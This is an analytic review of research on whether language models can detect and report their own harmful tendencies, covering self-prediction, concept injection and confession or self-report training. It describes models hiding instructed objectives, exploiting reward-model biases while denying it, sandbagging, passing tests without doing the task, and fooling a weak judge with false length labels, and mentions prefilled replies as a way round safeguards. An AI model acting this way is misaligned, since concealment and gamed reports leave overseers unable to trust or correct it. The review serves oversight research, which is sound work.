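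Variengien labels the work "quick experimental results", and an earlier study found the opposite error. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan and colleagues, 2025) found that models were overconfident about whether they would succeed at tasks, and that several became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Some models became less overconfident after failures they could see in the conversation, but others did not. The two results may be compatible, since the earlier study concerns particular tasks and older models, while Variengien's concerns an overall score and newer models.

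A model that is wrong about its abilities can also be wrong about how harmful it could be, because the damage it could do depends partly on its abilities. For example, a model that assumes it is an older, weaker system might sincerely answer that it couldn't help anyone break into a computer network.

### From traits to harm

If these results carry over to harm, a model's answer about what it would do in a specific situation should predict its behaviour better than a general claim to be harmless. Nearly all ordinary chat models describe themselves as harmless, so that answer cannot distinguish safer models from more dangerous ones. Even an accurate general answer is a poor guide to particular cases, because a model that gives harmful answers in 1% of all conversations might give them in half of its conversations about one drug.

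None of these studies has tested that prediction directly, which would mean asking ordinary models both questions and measuring the same harmful behaviour in separate conversations. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* included sycophancy and implicit bias, which can harm people, when it compared specific and general questions, but it did not include dangerous advice or help with crime. The steering study covered only risk-taking in games. Contreras measured caution and refusal, not the harm in what the models wrote.

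The nearest comparison on clearly harmful behaviour comes from models that Vaugrante and colleagues fine-tuned. The models' choices in hypothetical situations matched measured harm slightly more closely than their general self-ratings did, but the difference was not reliable.

Blandfort and Pawar's results give the best reason for caution. The models they tested predicted their own behaviour poorly even when shown the exact test items, most of which came from tests of harmful behaviour. Asking a model about a specific situation may therefore be better than asking about its general character, but still not good enough. The predictions may have been poor partly because Blandfort and Pawar asked for a rate over many runs, while Gondil asked about a single upcoming answer.

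The form of a question can also change the result. Contreras wrote some items as short scenarios with four possible responses, to measure the same tendencies as the direct statements. The two kinds of item ranked the models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −0.07). A developer who replaces "I am harmless" with a scenario would need to check the new question against behaviour too, because a more specific question does not necessarily measure the right thing.

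The theory of planned behaviour also applies only to acts that a person chooses deliberately. A model's statement that it would not do something in a given setting may help predict whether it will write a threat, which it can recognise and decline to write. Such a statement is less likely to help predict whether the model will recommend a dangerous dose that it believes is safe, because the model can truthfully say that it intends to give safe advice and still cause harm.

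## Whether the judgment draws on anything private to the model

A model that behaves like a typical chat model can judge its own harmfulness fairly well just by knowing what such models are usually like. Suppose it receives 500 requests about weapons and 500 about household chemicals, and gives harmful answers to 10% of the weapons requests and none of the others. If it labels every weapons request risky and every household request safe, as anyone might, its labels have an AUROC of 0.76. Now suppose fine-tuning makes it also give harmful answers to 40% of the household requests. If its labels stay the same, their AUROC drops to 0.30, which is worse than guessing, and they give the developer no warning of the change.

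The model's labels could give that warning only if they depended on something that changed when the model did. Privileged access would reduce a danger that Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, describes in Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*: one part of a model "doing something wacky and dangerous" while another part doesn't detect it.

The fine-tuned models in Vaugrante and colleagues' study rated themselves as more harmful, but this doesn't show that they had privileged access. A model that has started to play a worse character could give the same ratings, and an outsider who had read the training data might too.

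### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced a direct test that compares how well a model and an outsider predict the model's behaviour. They described a prompt to a model and asked about a feature of the answer it would give, such as the answer's second character or whether the model would choose the option that made more money. Then they ran the prompt to check. The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning in words.

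Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. They also trained both models to predict GPT-4o's behaviour. The table shows accuracy on tasks left out of the training.

| Predictor | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
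|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted themselves better than the other model did. GPT-4o was the more capable of the two, so if general ability had determined accuracy, it should have been better at predicting both models. More examples would probably not have changed this result, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The much weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when predicting itself.

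Another experiment more closely resembles the case of a model that someone has altered. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, which also changed how it responded to other prompts. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

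So when a model changes, its predictions about itself can partly change to match. Binder and colleagues argue, plausibly, that another model trained on the same answers would be unlikely to change in the same way, but they did not check whether an outsider could have predicted the change. The altered model was also wrong about its new behaviour nearly two-thirds of the time.

The models' advantage in predicting their own behaviour disappeared on the tasks most like harm. Llama learned to predict whether it would drop its answer when a user challenged it, a form of sycophancy, and was right 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained to make the same prediction about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. Models also did no better than always guessing the most common answer when the behaviour was a long text, as most harmful advice is. This happened, for example, when they had to predict the sentiment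 of a film review they would write.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behavior by self-simulation, in which it internally computes the beginning of its answer and then identifies the feature in question, such as the second character. A long answer, such as a whole film review, would not fit into that single computation. If they are right, a model might be able to predict that it will open with "Sure" but not that its fourth paragraph will recommend a dangerous dose.

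### What an outsider could do at the same cost

Binder and colleagues' outsider was another language model, but other outsiders might do better. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if its method of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

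In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows the person the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then report a fever correctly, but so could anyone else who saw the thermometer.

Song and colleagues applied this standard to Comșa and Shanahan's example of a model inferring its own sampling temperature. They had four GPT and Gemini models write sentences at a range of temperatures and then say whether the temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a "factual" one, whatever the real temperature. When the researchers kept only the clearly high and clearly low temperatures, the models judged their own sentences no better than chance, and no better than other models judged them.

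Temperature may be an unfairly hard test, though. It is applied only after the network has computed its scores for the next word, so it doesn't directly affect those computations. A tendency to give harmful advice, by contrast, must affect the computations that produce the advice.

The cost condition matters for harm because a developer could run a model thousands of times and count the harmful answers. That would be more reliable than nearly any self-assessment, but it would take far more compute. A judge model that reads one answer uses about as much compute as asking the original model about that answer, so a self-assessment has to be more reliable than the judge model's assessment.

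Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether a model's confidence reflects anything specific to that model. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, law, maths and scientific coding, and then had the models try.

Moran and Whiting compared the models in pairs. If Claude predicts that it can answer a question and Gemini predicts that it can't, Claude should do better than Gemini on that question. On general knowledge, the rank correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in performance averaged only 0.037. That correlation came from pairs in which one model was more accurate overall, and it disappeared between models of similar accuracy. Moran and Whiting write that Claude's self-assessments were as likely to describe Gemini's performance as Claude's own.

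On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones looked hard and differed mainly in their threshold for saying yes. Their shared impression of difficulty was not very accurate. On general knowledge, it had a correlation of 0.59 with actual difficulty, but this fell to 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all the models agreed.

In an apparent exception, differences in confidence predicted performance on one set of maths problems even between equally accurate models, but the effect came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length. Those reasoning models often solved the problem first and then reported whether they had succeeded. A model could similarly judge its own harmfulness by drafting an answer and reading it. That might well be useful, but a developer could get the same draft by running the model.

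Moran and Whiting also compared two ways of predicting whether a model would be right. They either asked the model itself 20 times, or asked all 20 models once each whether they could get it right and averaged the answers. The 20-model average had the higher AUROC in six of seven comparisons and was almost level in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, it scored 0.75, against 0.62 for Haiku's own answers.

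These results are compatible with those in *Looking Inward*. Binder and colleagues' models needed training to predict their own behavior, and Moran and Whiting gave theirs no such training. Also, the second character of a model's answer depends only on the model, whereas whether the answer is correct depends on the world too. Harmfulness is more like correctness in this respect.

But polling other models would be a poor way to catch an altered model. In the household chemicals example, other models would all expect the weapons requests to be the risky ones. Moran and Whiting tested ordinary models, whose strengths and weaknesses are fairly similar, so their study doesn't show whether a model can tell when it has become very different from the rest.

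### Concept injection

It is hard to check a model's report about its internal states because researchers rarely know what those states are. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by putting a known state into the model, a method called concept injection. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares it to neurosurgery. It works as follows:

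1. The researcher asks the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and records its activations just before it replies. Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves a pattern that represents bread.
2. In a new conversation, the researcher tells the model that someone may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. On some trials, the researcher adds the bread pattern to the activations at one layer of the network, from just before the question until the end of the reply. On control trials, nothing is added.
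4. A judge model checks whether the reply reports an injected thought before naming it, and whether it names the right concept.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The standard Claude models that Lindsey tested reported no injected thoughts in 100 control trials.

Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought before it had written anything about the concept, so it must have used its activations. Once a model has written three sentences about bread, it can infer from the text that something is pushing it towards bread, and so can any other reader.

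Lindsey also tested more mundane explanations. Injection did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model also did not seem to report detections only because doing so let it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When the prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections.

Opus 4.1 did much worse without a hint about what to look for. When asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it said yes more often under injection, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised anything. A developer who suspects nothing would also have to ask a general question, because they wouldn't know what to look for.

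The absence of false alarms is only limited evidence that the model's detections would be reliable in use. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would produce no false alarms in 100 trials more than a third of the time. If one conversation in 1,000 involved an altered state, a detector with that false-alarm rate and a 20% hit rate would raise about 50 false alarms for each correct detection.

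Users can sometimes write the start of a model's reply, which is a common way to get around safeguards. Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model can disown words put into its reply this way. Lindsey forced a model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey injected the activation pattern for "bread" before the forced answer, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason, as people do when they explain their choices. Its judgment therefore drew partly on its earlier activations, which a reader of the conversation can't see. Since the model made up its reason, the rest of such a report may be unreliable too.

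### Noticing something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that results from experiments like these should be called introspection only if two conditions are met. The model must use information that the input alone does not provide, and it must represent its internal state *as* its own instead of merely reacting to it. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the total size of the activations passes a threshold would meet the first condition but not the second.

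Some earlier experiments fail even the first test. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some examples of each group, and asked it to sort new sentences. Its success appeared to show that it had access to its own activations. But Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that were given only the words, before the network had processed them, and these did as well as the model or better. When the groups were defined by an arbitrary pattern in the activations, unrelated to what the sentences meant, the model did little better than it would have by always naming the larger group.

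Researchers could easily make the same mistake with harm. Suppose they find a pattern of activations that appears when a model is about to deceive someone, and the model can report when the pattern is present. If the pattern appears mostly on requests for sales copy, the model may only be recognising those requests.

Concept injection avoids this problem, because the prompt is the same whether or not the researcher injects anything. But Singh and colleagues question what the model is detecting. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the model's activations alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could tell injected trials from normal ones, much as Claude had, but they also often reported an injected thought in the gaslight condition. When the researchers added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the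 prompt, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

The models' mislabelling of the gaslight trials is weak evidence against them when "injection" and "nothing" are the only choices, because the prompt really had done something odd. Their failure with three choices is stronger evidence, and suggests that they detected something unusual without identifying its source. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

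For safety purposes, the model's general sense that something is wrong might be enough. A developer would want to hear about it whether the cause was a hostile prompt or a tampered network, and would not much care whether the model represented its state as its own. But this kind of warning doesn't distinguish dangerous oddities from harmless ones, such as an obsession with bread.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models often detect an injected concept but can't name it. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies at the best layer, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Llama's highest figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection on a control trial, although there were only 30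 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three-quarters of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something has happened, and name the right concept mainly because the injection makes them more likely to talk about it.

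To check that noticing and naming are separate, researchers made the concept word appear earlier in the conversation, as if the model had said it. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its rate of noticing by up to 11.4. Naming increased more than noticing at every layer.

They also found more false reports under injection than Lindsey had. At many layers, an injected Qwen was as likely to say yes when asked whether the researcher had injected a *different* model as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better layers, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time. It said yes to the real question more often than that there, so some detection remains after subtracting the false reports, but less than the raw rates suggest.

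This weakens the case for preferring an answer in words over a yes-or-no detector, because a model that detected a harmful change but described it as "apple" would be no more informative than the detector.

### Signals that the model's answer leaves out

These low detection rates may understate how much the models detect internally. A method called the logit lens converts the activations at an earlier layer directly into word probabilities, which gives an estimate of what the network would answer if it stopped there. Lederman and Mahowald applied it to trials in which the model's answer was that it detected nothing. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times as high as on control trials, but they dropped again in the last layers. Injection lowered the odds of "yes" on unrelated questions, so the rise was not due to a general push towards agreeing.

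*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers injected a concept while the model was reading an earlier part of the conversation, then asked the model about it. According to their summary, the model almost certainly answers "no" to a plain question, although the injection makes "yes" very slightly more likely. When the prompt included an accurate account of how such introspection could work, the model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. To check whether any long document would have the same effect, they also tested meaningless filler text of the same length, as listed in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*.

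The informative prompt also made the model better at identifying which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. The information in its answers rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give about 3.2 bits. Lederman and Mahowald object that this set-up doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from becoming more likely to mention it.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues traced how one open model, Gemma 3 27B, detects injections. Some features, which they call gates, make the model answer "no" by default. Other features in earlier layers respond to many kinds of disturbance and switch the gates off. The model names the injected concept using largely separate parts of later layers, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's results.

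The ability to detect injected thoughts seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, the ability appeared during training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Assistant training also seems to suppress the reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, the model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states as they learn to refuse.

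They call this ability "underelicited", but most of the increase could be a change in the model's bias toward saying yes. With the refusal direction removed, d′, which measures how well the model tells injected trials from normal ones, was about 1.8. The d′ before removal depends on the true false-alarm rate. If that rate was 0.1%, which a few hundred trials could easily miss, d′ was about 1.9, so the removal made the model readier to say yes without making it better at telling the trials apart. If the rate was 1%, d′ was about 1.1, so the removal did make the model better at telling them apart.

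A second intervention is more convincing. Macar and colleagues trained a single pattern and added it to the activations on every trial. Detection of new concepts rose by 75 percentage points, with no increase in false alarms. Because the pattern was the same on every trial, it carried no information about which trials were injected, so that information must already have been in the network.

Training models to describe themselves as harmless might similarly suppress a signal about harm. It would be worth checking this by removing the refusal direction from a copy of the model kept for testing, since the altered model would be unsafe to release. But a developer who can edit or read a model's activations may not need to ask it. If the signal is clearest in the middle layers, a classifier could read it there, and by Song and colleagues' standard the model would have no advantage if that classifier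 were as reliable and needed no more computation.

### A year of replications

In *LLM Introspection*, published on December 4 by the research organisation Eleos AI, Shiller (2026) repeated the existing injection experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller examined how far models' denials come from a learned idea that AIs have no mental states, and tested how much of the evidence other explanations could account for without introspection. The paper concludes that the results are "fairly messy" and that these other factors generally undermine the case for introspection.

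Shiller's argument depends partly on the assumption that we should not expect introspection to arise from current training unless there is good evidence for it. Someone who starts out neutral could read the same messy evidence as more favourable to introspection, especially given the circuit that Macar and colleagues found. The disagreement is also partly about what "introspection" means. A network can contain a working detector for disturbances without having anything like the self-knowledge that the word suggests.

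Shiller notes that the most plausible candidates for real introspection are models whose activations only their developers can access. Outsiders have explained much of the effect in open models, and Shiller argues that it is now up to researchers with that access to show that their models are different.

### From an injected word to harm

Even if every result in favour of introspection holds up, noticing an injected word is very different from knowing one's own tendencies. An injection is present in the activations when the model answers, but a tendency to give bad medical advice may leave no trace in them until someone asks a medical question. A question such as "Are you harmful?" may not produce that trace.

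An injection is also foreign to the network, which learned to process text without it. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so harmful advice may become normal for the model and go undetected. But Wang and colleagues found that training a model to gamble mostly added a fixed steering vector, which is much like a permanent injection. If harmful fine-tuning often works this way, the rest of the network might still detect the vector as foreign. Researchers could test this by asking fine-tuned models the injection question.

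And a model that noticed the change would still have to judge whether it was a sign of harm. The concept "poison" might come up because the model is about to help a murderer or to tell a parent which plants to keep away from a toddler. None of the injection experiments asked models to tell such cases apart.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether an altered model predicts the harm in its own outputs better than an equally informed outsider does. Researchers could test this by running Binder and colleagues' contest with fine-tuned models like those Vaugrante and Weckauff studied.

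Researchers would first train several copies of one model, some on harmful data about different subjects, such as medicine or code, and others on equally unusual but harmless data. Each copy would answer a few hundred requests, perhaps 20 times each, in separate conversations. People, or judge models unrelated to the copies, would grade every answer to give each copy a harm rate for each request.

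Each copy would then predict how likely its own answer to each request was to be harmful. The original model would also predict how likely the copy's answers were to be harmful, given the same prompt, description of the fine-tuning data and sample of graded answers. The original is a good choice of outsider because it shares nearly everything with the copy except the alteration.

Binder and colleagues trained their outsider on the other model's behaviour. Here, training the original model on a copy's harmful answers might make it harmful in the same way, and it would then be more like a second copy than an outsider. Putting the information in the prompt instead avoids this.

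Harmful fine-tuning can also make a model worse at judging any text, as it seems to have done to Weckauff and colleagues' models. A copy could therefore do worse than the original even if it had private information. To detect this, the copies should predict not only their own harm but also one another's. The table gives invented AUROCs for one possible result.

| Predictor | Harm in the medical copy's answers | Harm in the code copy's answers |
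|---|---|---|
| Medical copy | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Code copy | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Original model | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Here the original model predicts each copy's harm slightly better than the copy itself does, so a developer who wanted a warning should ask the original. Each copy predicts its own harm much better than the other copy does, which would be good evidence of privileged access if the original did not do better than both.

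The comparison should focus on requests where fine-tuning changed the harm rate, because general knowledge is enough to predict the rate for the others. It should include some requests with very short answers, in case the copies can predict a single choice but not a page of advice. If the copies are allowed to reason before they predict, they could draft an answer and grade it, so the outsider should also receive a draft from the copy.

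Some copies should be harmful only when a trigger appears in the prompt, and neither side should be told the trigger. The graded answers would then look safe, giving an outsider little reason to suspect anything. Private access would help most in this case, but this is also where Wang and colleagues' model did worse than the original at reporting what it had learned.

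## Training models to report their own misbehaviour

A model can fail to report harm because it does not know it caused any, or because it knows and does not say so. Developers have begun to train models to be honest about their own conduct, which directly addresses concealment. This training can help with ignorance only if the model already has the information in some usable form, like the signals that Lederman and Mahowald found in the middle layers of models that denied noticing an injection.

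### Ignorance and concealment

Concealment occurs even in models that were not built for experiments. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Qwen3 models, whose Chinese developer trained them to avoid politically sensitive topics. When asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, the models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, so they had the facts. When asked to classify their own answers as true or false, they did nearly as well as an uncensored model, so a follow-up question was enough to recover much of what the first answer had hidden.

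Ignorance is harder to demonstrate, but AuditBench, a collection of models that researchers trained to have hidden habits, provides a good example. Some of these models learned a habit from documents about a fictional model that had it, and others from example conversations that showed it. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) point out in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that the models taught with documents readily described their habits when asked, while those taught with conversations rarely did. Nobody had yet trained either group to hide its habits, so the second group probably could not put its habits into words. A harmful habit that a model picks up by accident is likely to come from examples too.

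When a model doesn't confess to lying, researchers often can't tell whether their method failed or the model had no lie to confess. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite. It surveys seven families of openly available models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and finds limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to give wrong answers may have learned to give them automatically, without believing they are wrong, in which case it has no lie to confess.

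### Counting false confessions

Training a model to confess usually raises the share of its misdeeds that it admits, but this could happen just because the model confesses more often, whether or not it misbehaved. To show that its confessions have become better at distinguishing misbehaviour from clean outputs, a developer also needs to measure how often it confesses to misbehaviour in clean outputs.

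Some models confess falsely without any such training. Cooney and colleagues asked three ordinary models about four habits that none of them had been taught, such as inventing citations. Llama 3.3 70B claimed to have them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two newer Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%.

They also put a set of yes-or-no questions to Llama and to a copy that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Both models answered yes to "Do you have a hidden objective?" and no to "Do you have a secret objective?" The altered copy's yes was correct but uninformative, because the original model gave the same answer.

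The false-confession rate can also differ from one fault to another, which a single average would hide. Prasanna and colleagues trained a copy of Llama to imitate a model with no hidden habits, then checked whether it would confess to any of 14 such habits. The rate never rose above 1.5% for 12 of them, but it reached 16.5% for the other two, building emotional bonds with users and promoting itself. When pressed to name a goal, the model often made one up about keeping users engaged or promoting its developer.

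### Confessions

Barak and colleagues describe training a model to write confessions that are rewarded only for honesty and cannot reduce the reward for the answer itself. A model that writes code that passes the tests without doing the job keeps its reward for passing, and it can earn another for admitting how it passed. They compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

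Barak and colleagues argue that even when a model is rewarded for cheating on a task, it will usually get more reward for admitting the cheat in its confession than for denying it. On a hard programming task, an honest attempt might succeed 10% of the time and a cheat 50% of the time, so training favours the cheat. A denial in the confession might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But a model that knows how it cheated can point to the relevant line of code, so the judge only has to check that line, not find the fault itself. If the judge accepts such admissions more than half the time, admitting the cheat earns more reward than denying it.

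This argument depends on the model knowing what it did. A model that misread the task doesn't know of any violation to report, so it would honestly say that it complied. That fits the finding that confessions fail more often when the model was confused than when it misbehaved intentionally. The method should therefore work better when a model cheats deliberately than when it recommends a dangerous dose of medicine that it believes is safe.

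To test whether confessions stay accurate when the judge is weak, the researchers trained a model with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, for example alternating between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at detecting the failures. The same judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy on failed answers kept rising until it was close to 100%. Confessions were also highly accurate when the model had met the requirement, so it had not learned to confess every time.

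That is good evidence of resolution, but on an easy case. In one example, the model's reasoning had already identified the likely fault before it answered, noting that its counts might not be exact.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training on a range of other tests, each with its own definition of bad behaviour. A judge model sorted the confessions into five groups. The model could:

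- say that the behaviour had made it fail an objective,
- mention the behaviour without counting it as a failure,
- say that it was unsure whether the behaviour had happened,
- leave the behaviour out,
- or deny it.

Training moved many confessions from "unsure" to a clear admission of failure when the bad behaviour had occurred. It changed little in the other cases, because even the untrained model mostly denied the behaviour or left it out of its confession.

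Training could raise the number of admissions without helping the model recognise any more of its faults, as the invented figures below show. More hits with few extra false alarms would normally mean that the model had become better at telling bad outputs from clean ones, but its "unsure" replies may already have separated the two before training.

| | Admits | Unsure | Denies or omits |
|---|---|---|---|
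| 100 bad outputs, before training | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 100 bad outputs, after training | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| 100 clean outputs, before training | 2 | 3 | 95 |
| 100 clean outputs, after training | 4 | 1 | 95 |

After training, the hit rate rises from 40% to 75% if only clear admissions count. If "unsure" also counts as a warning, the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 5% both before and after training. Calculating an AUROC over all five groups, before and after training, would show whether the model had become better at telling the two kinds of output apart.

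The results also depend on where the judge sets the boundary between groups, which explains most of the apparent decline on the sandbagging test. But it was reasonable to require the model to give its motive on that test, because the motive distinguishes sandbagging from an honest mistake.

The judge needs no answer key, so developers can add confessions to all of a model's training instead of only to special safety exercises. The drawback of the fixed format, which Barak and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model may answer everything on the form honestly and still leave out a fault the form doesn't cover.

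### From small errors to hidden objectives

*Spilling the Beans* tests self-report fine-tuning, a method that needs far fewer resources. The researchers wrote 385 school-level questions and used each twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. After each answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the model replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples, including the wrong answers, so the model learned both to make mistakes and to admit them.

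The researchers then gave the model long tasks unlike anything in the training. In half of the runs, its instructions included an undesirable objective and an order to keep it secret. Afterwards, they asked the model directly whether it had a hidden objective.

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective, so its F1 score was 0. After training, its score was 0.98, and it falsely confessed in 0% to 1% of runs with no hidden objective. These figures imply that it admitted to about 96% or 97% of its hidden objectives. When questioned further, it revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, whereas the original model revealed none.

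The low false-alarm rate shows that the trained model does not confess to everything. But it does not show that training gave the model new knowledge about itself, because the objective was in its instructions all along. The original GPT-4.1 may have been just as able to tell the two kinds of run apart, but with a threshold for admitting the objective that was too high for any case to meet. Lowering such a threshold makes the answers far more useful to a developer, but it only reduces concealment and does not improve the model's knowledge of itself.

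Another experiment suggests that this training teaches a model to report what it believes. The researchers chose hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer, which it apparently believed. In one version of the training, the model's second reply followed the facts and called this answer false, while in another it followed the model's belief and called the answer true. Training on the facts mostly failed to make the model honest about hidden objectives, but training on its beliefs largely succeeded. Using the method on faults that a model cannot detect would therefore train it to contradict its own beliefs, which might make it less honest.

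Questions about harm worked worst. The trained model readily admitted to having a hidden objective or to breaking its developer's rules, but it was less willing to call its conduct harmful. This was partly because some objectives, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, were not obviously harmful. The researchers also suspect that safety training makes models reluctant to describe themselves as "harmful" or "unsafe". If so, a developer may learn more by asking whether a model followed its instructions than whether it did harm.

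A confession also showed only what the model had been instructed to do, not whether it had done it. On the hardest task the model succeeded only 45% of the time, so more than half of its confessions on that task would be false alarms if read as reports of harm done.

As a side effect, the training made the model less likely to follow the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. It followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. This may explain some of the improvement, because confessing meant disobeying an order to keep quiet, but the researchers doubt that it is the main cause. The training did not stop the misbehaviour, since the model was about as likely as before to complete its hidden objectives.

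### Reports from a separate adapter

Confession training and self-report fine-tuning both change the weights that a model uses for its ordinary work. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off, to do the reporting. The model answers with the adapter off, so training the adapter cannot change the answers. The developer then switches the adapter on, and the model reviews its answer in writing, ending with "pass" or "fail".

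They tested this on a version of the altered Llama that Cooney and colleagues questioned. Its makers had invented biases for a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. One bias was to give higher scores to answers that mention a country's population where it is irrelevant. The makers trained Llama to exploit these biases and never to admit it. Half of the test answers contained such an exploit. The d′ values below follow from the two rates that Dietz and colleagues report.

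| Reviewer | Exploits flagged | Clean answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered Llama, no adapter | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| Original Llama, reading the same answers | 46.1% | 1.7% | 2.0 |
| Altered Llama, adapter on for the whole conversation | 96.6% | 4.7% | 3.5 |
| Altered Llama, adapter on only for the review | 96.6% | 22.0% | 2.6 |

The adapter made the model better at telling exploits from clean answers, as well as more likely to report exploits. At a threshold where it also flagged 4.7% of clean answers, the original Llama would have caught only about 63% of the exploits, based on its d′ of 2.0.

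The last two rows show why the hit rate is not enough. Both versions flagged 96.6% of the exploits, but one flagged nearly five times as many clean answers as the other. If only 1% of answers contained an exploit, about 17% of the flags from the version with fewer false alarms would be correct, compared with about 4% of the other's. The two versions also used different training data, but the version with fewer false alarms did equally well when Dietz and colleagues changed only its data.

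The version that worked from the activations of the original answer did worse than the one that processed the whole conversation again with the adapter on. Barak and colleagues hope that a model's original activations will improve its confessions, but preserving them unchanged brought no advantage here. This result is tentative because Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once.

The adapter's reviews often named the invented bias that an answer had exploited. The original Llama could not have done this, because it had no information about these biases. But the altered Llama learned about them in training and could presumably recognise the same exploit in anyone's writing. Naming the bias therefore doesn't show that it had privileged access to what happened inside it as it wrote the answer. A fairer comparison would be with the original Llama, given a list of the biases and trained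 to review answers in the same way.

In some reviews, the model described an exploit correctly but argued that it was legitimate and gave a verdict of "pass". These cases count as misses even though the model identified the exploit, so a developer should read the reviews as well as the verdicts.

The adapters usually worked on kinds of misbehaviour they had not been trained on, but they did badly on fabricated statistics. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without registering that it is false. Adding fabricated statistics to the training helped, so training can sometimes overcome ignorance by teaching a model what to check for. The model may be learning to spot signs in the text that any judge could use.

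In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama to have known habits, then trained one adapter to make each copy describe its own. They then applied the adapter to the 56 models in AuditBench, which had other habits and had been trained not to reveal them. With the adapter, 50 of these models gave at least one correct description of their habits.

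Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mostly brings out knowledge the model already has. In a smaller model, adding one fixed vector to the activations at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. As with the fixed pattern that Macar and colleagues added, the information in those descriptions must have come from the rest of the network.

But the adapter also produced many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that were secretly sandbagging, 33.0% of the responses described something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that were not sandbagging. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6, far too low to rely on when judging a single model. They acknowledge that the adapter tends to attribute habits from its training to models that don't have them.

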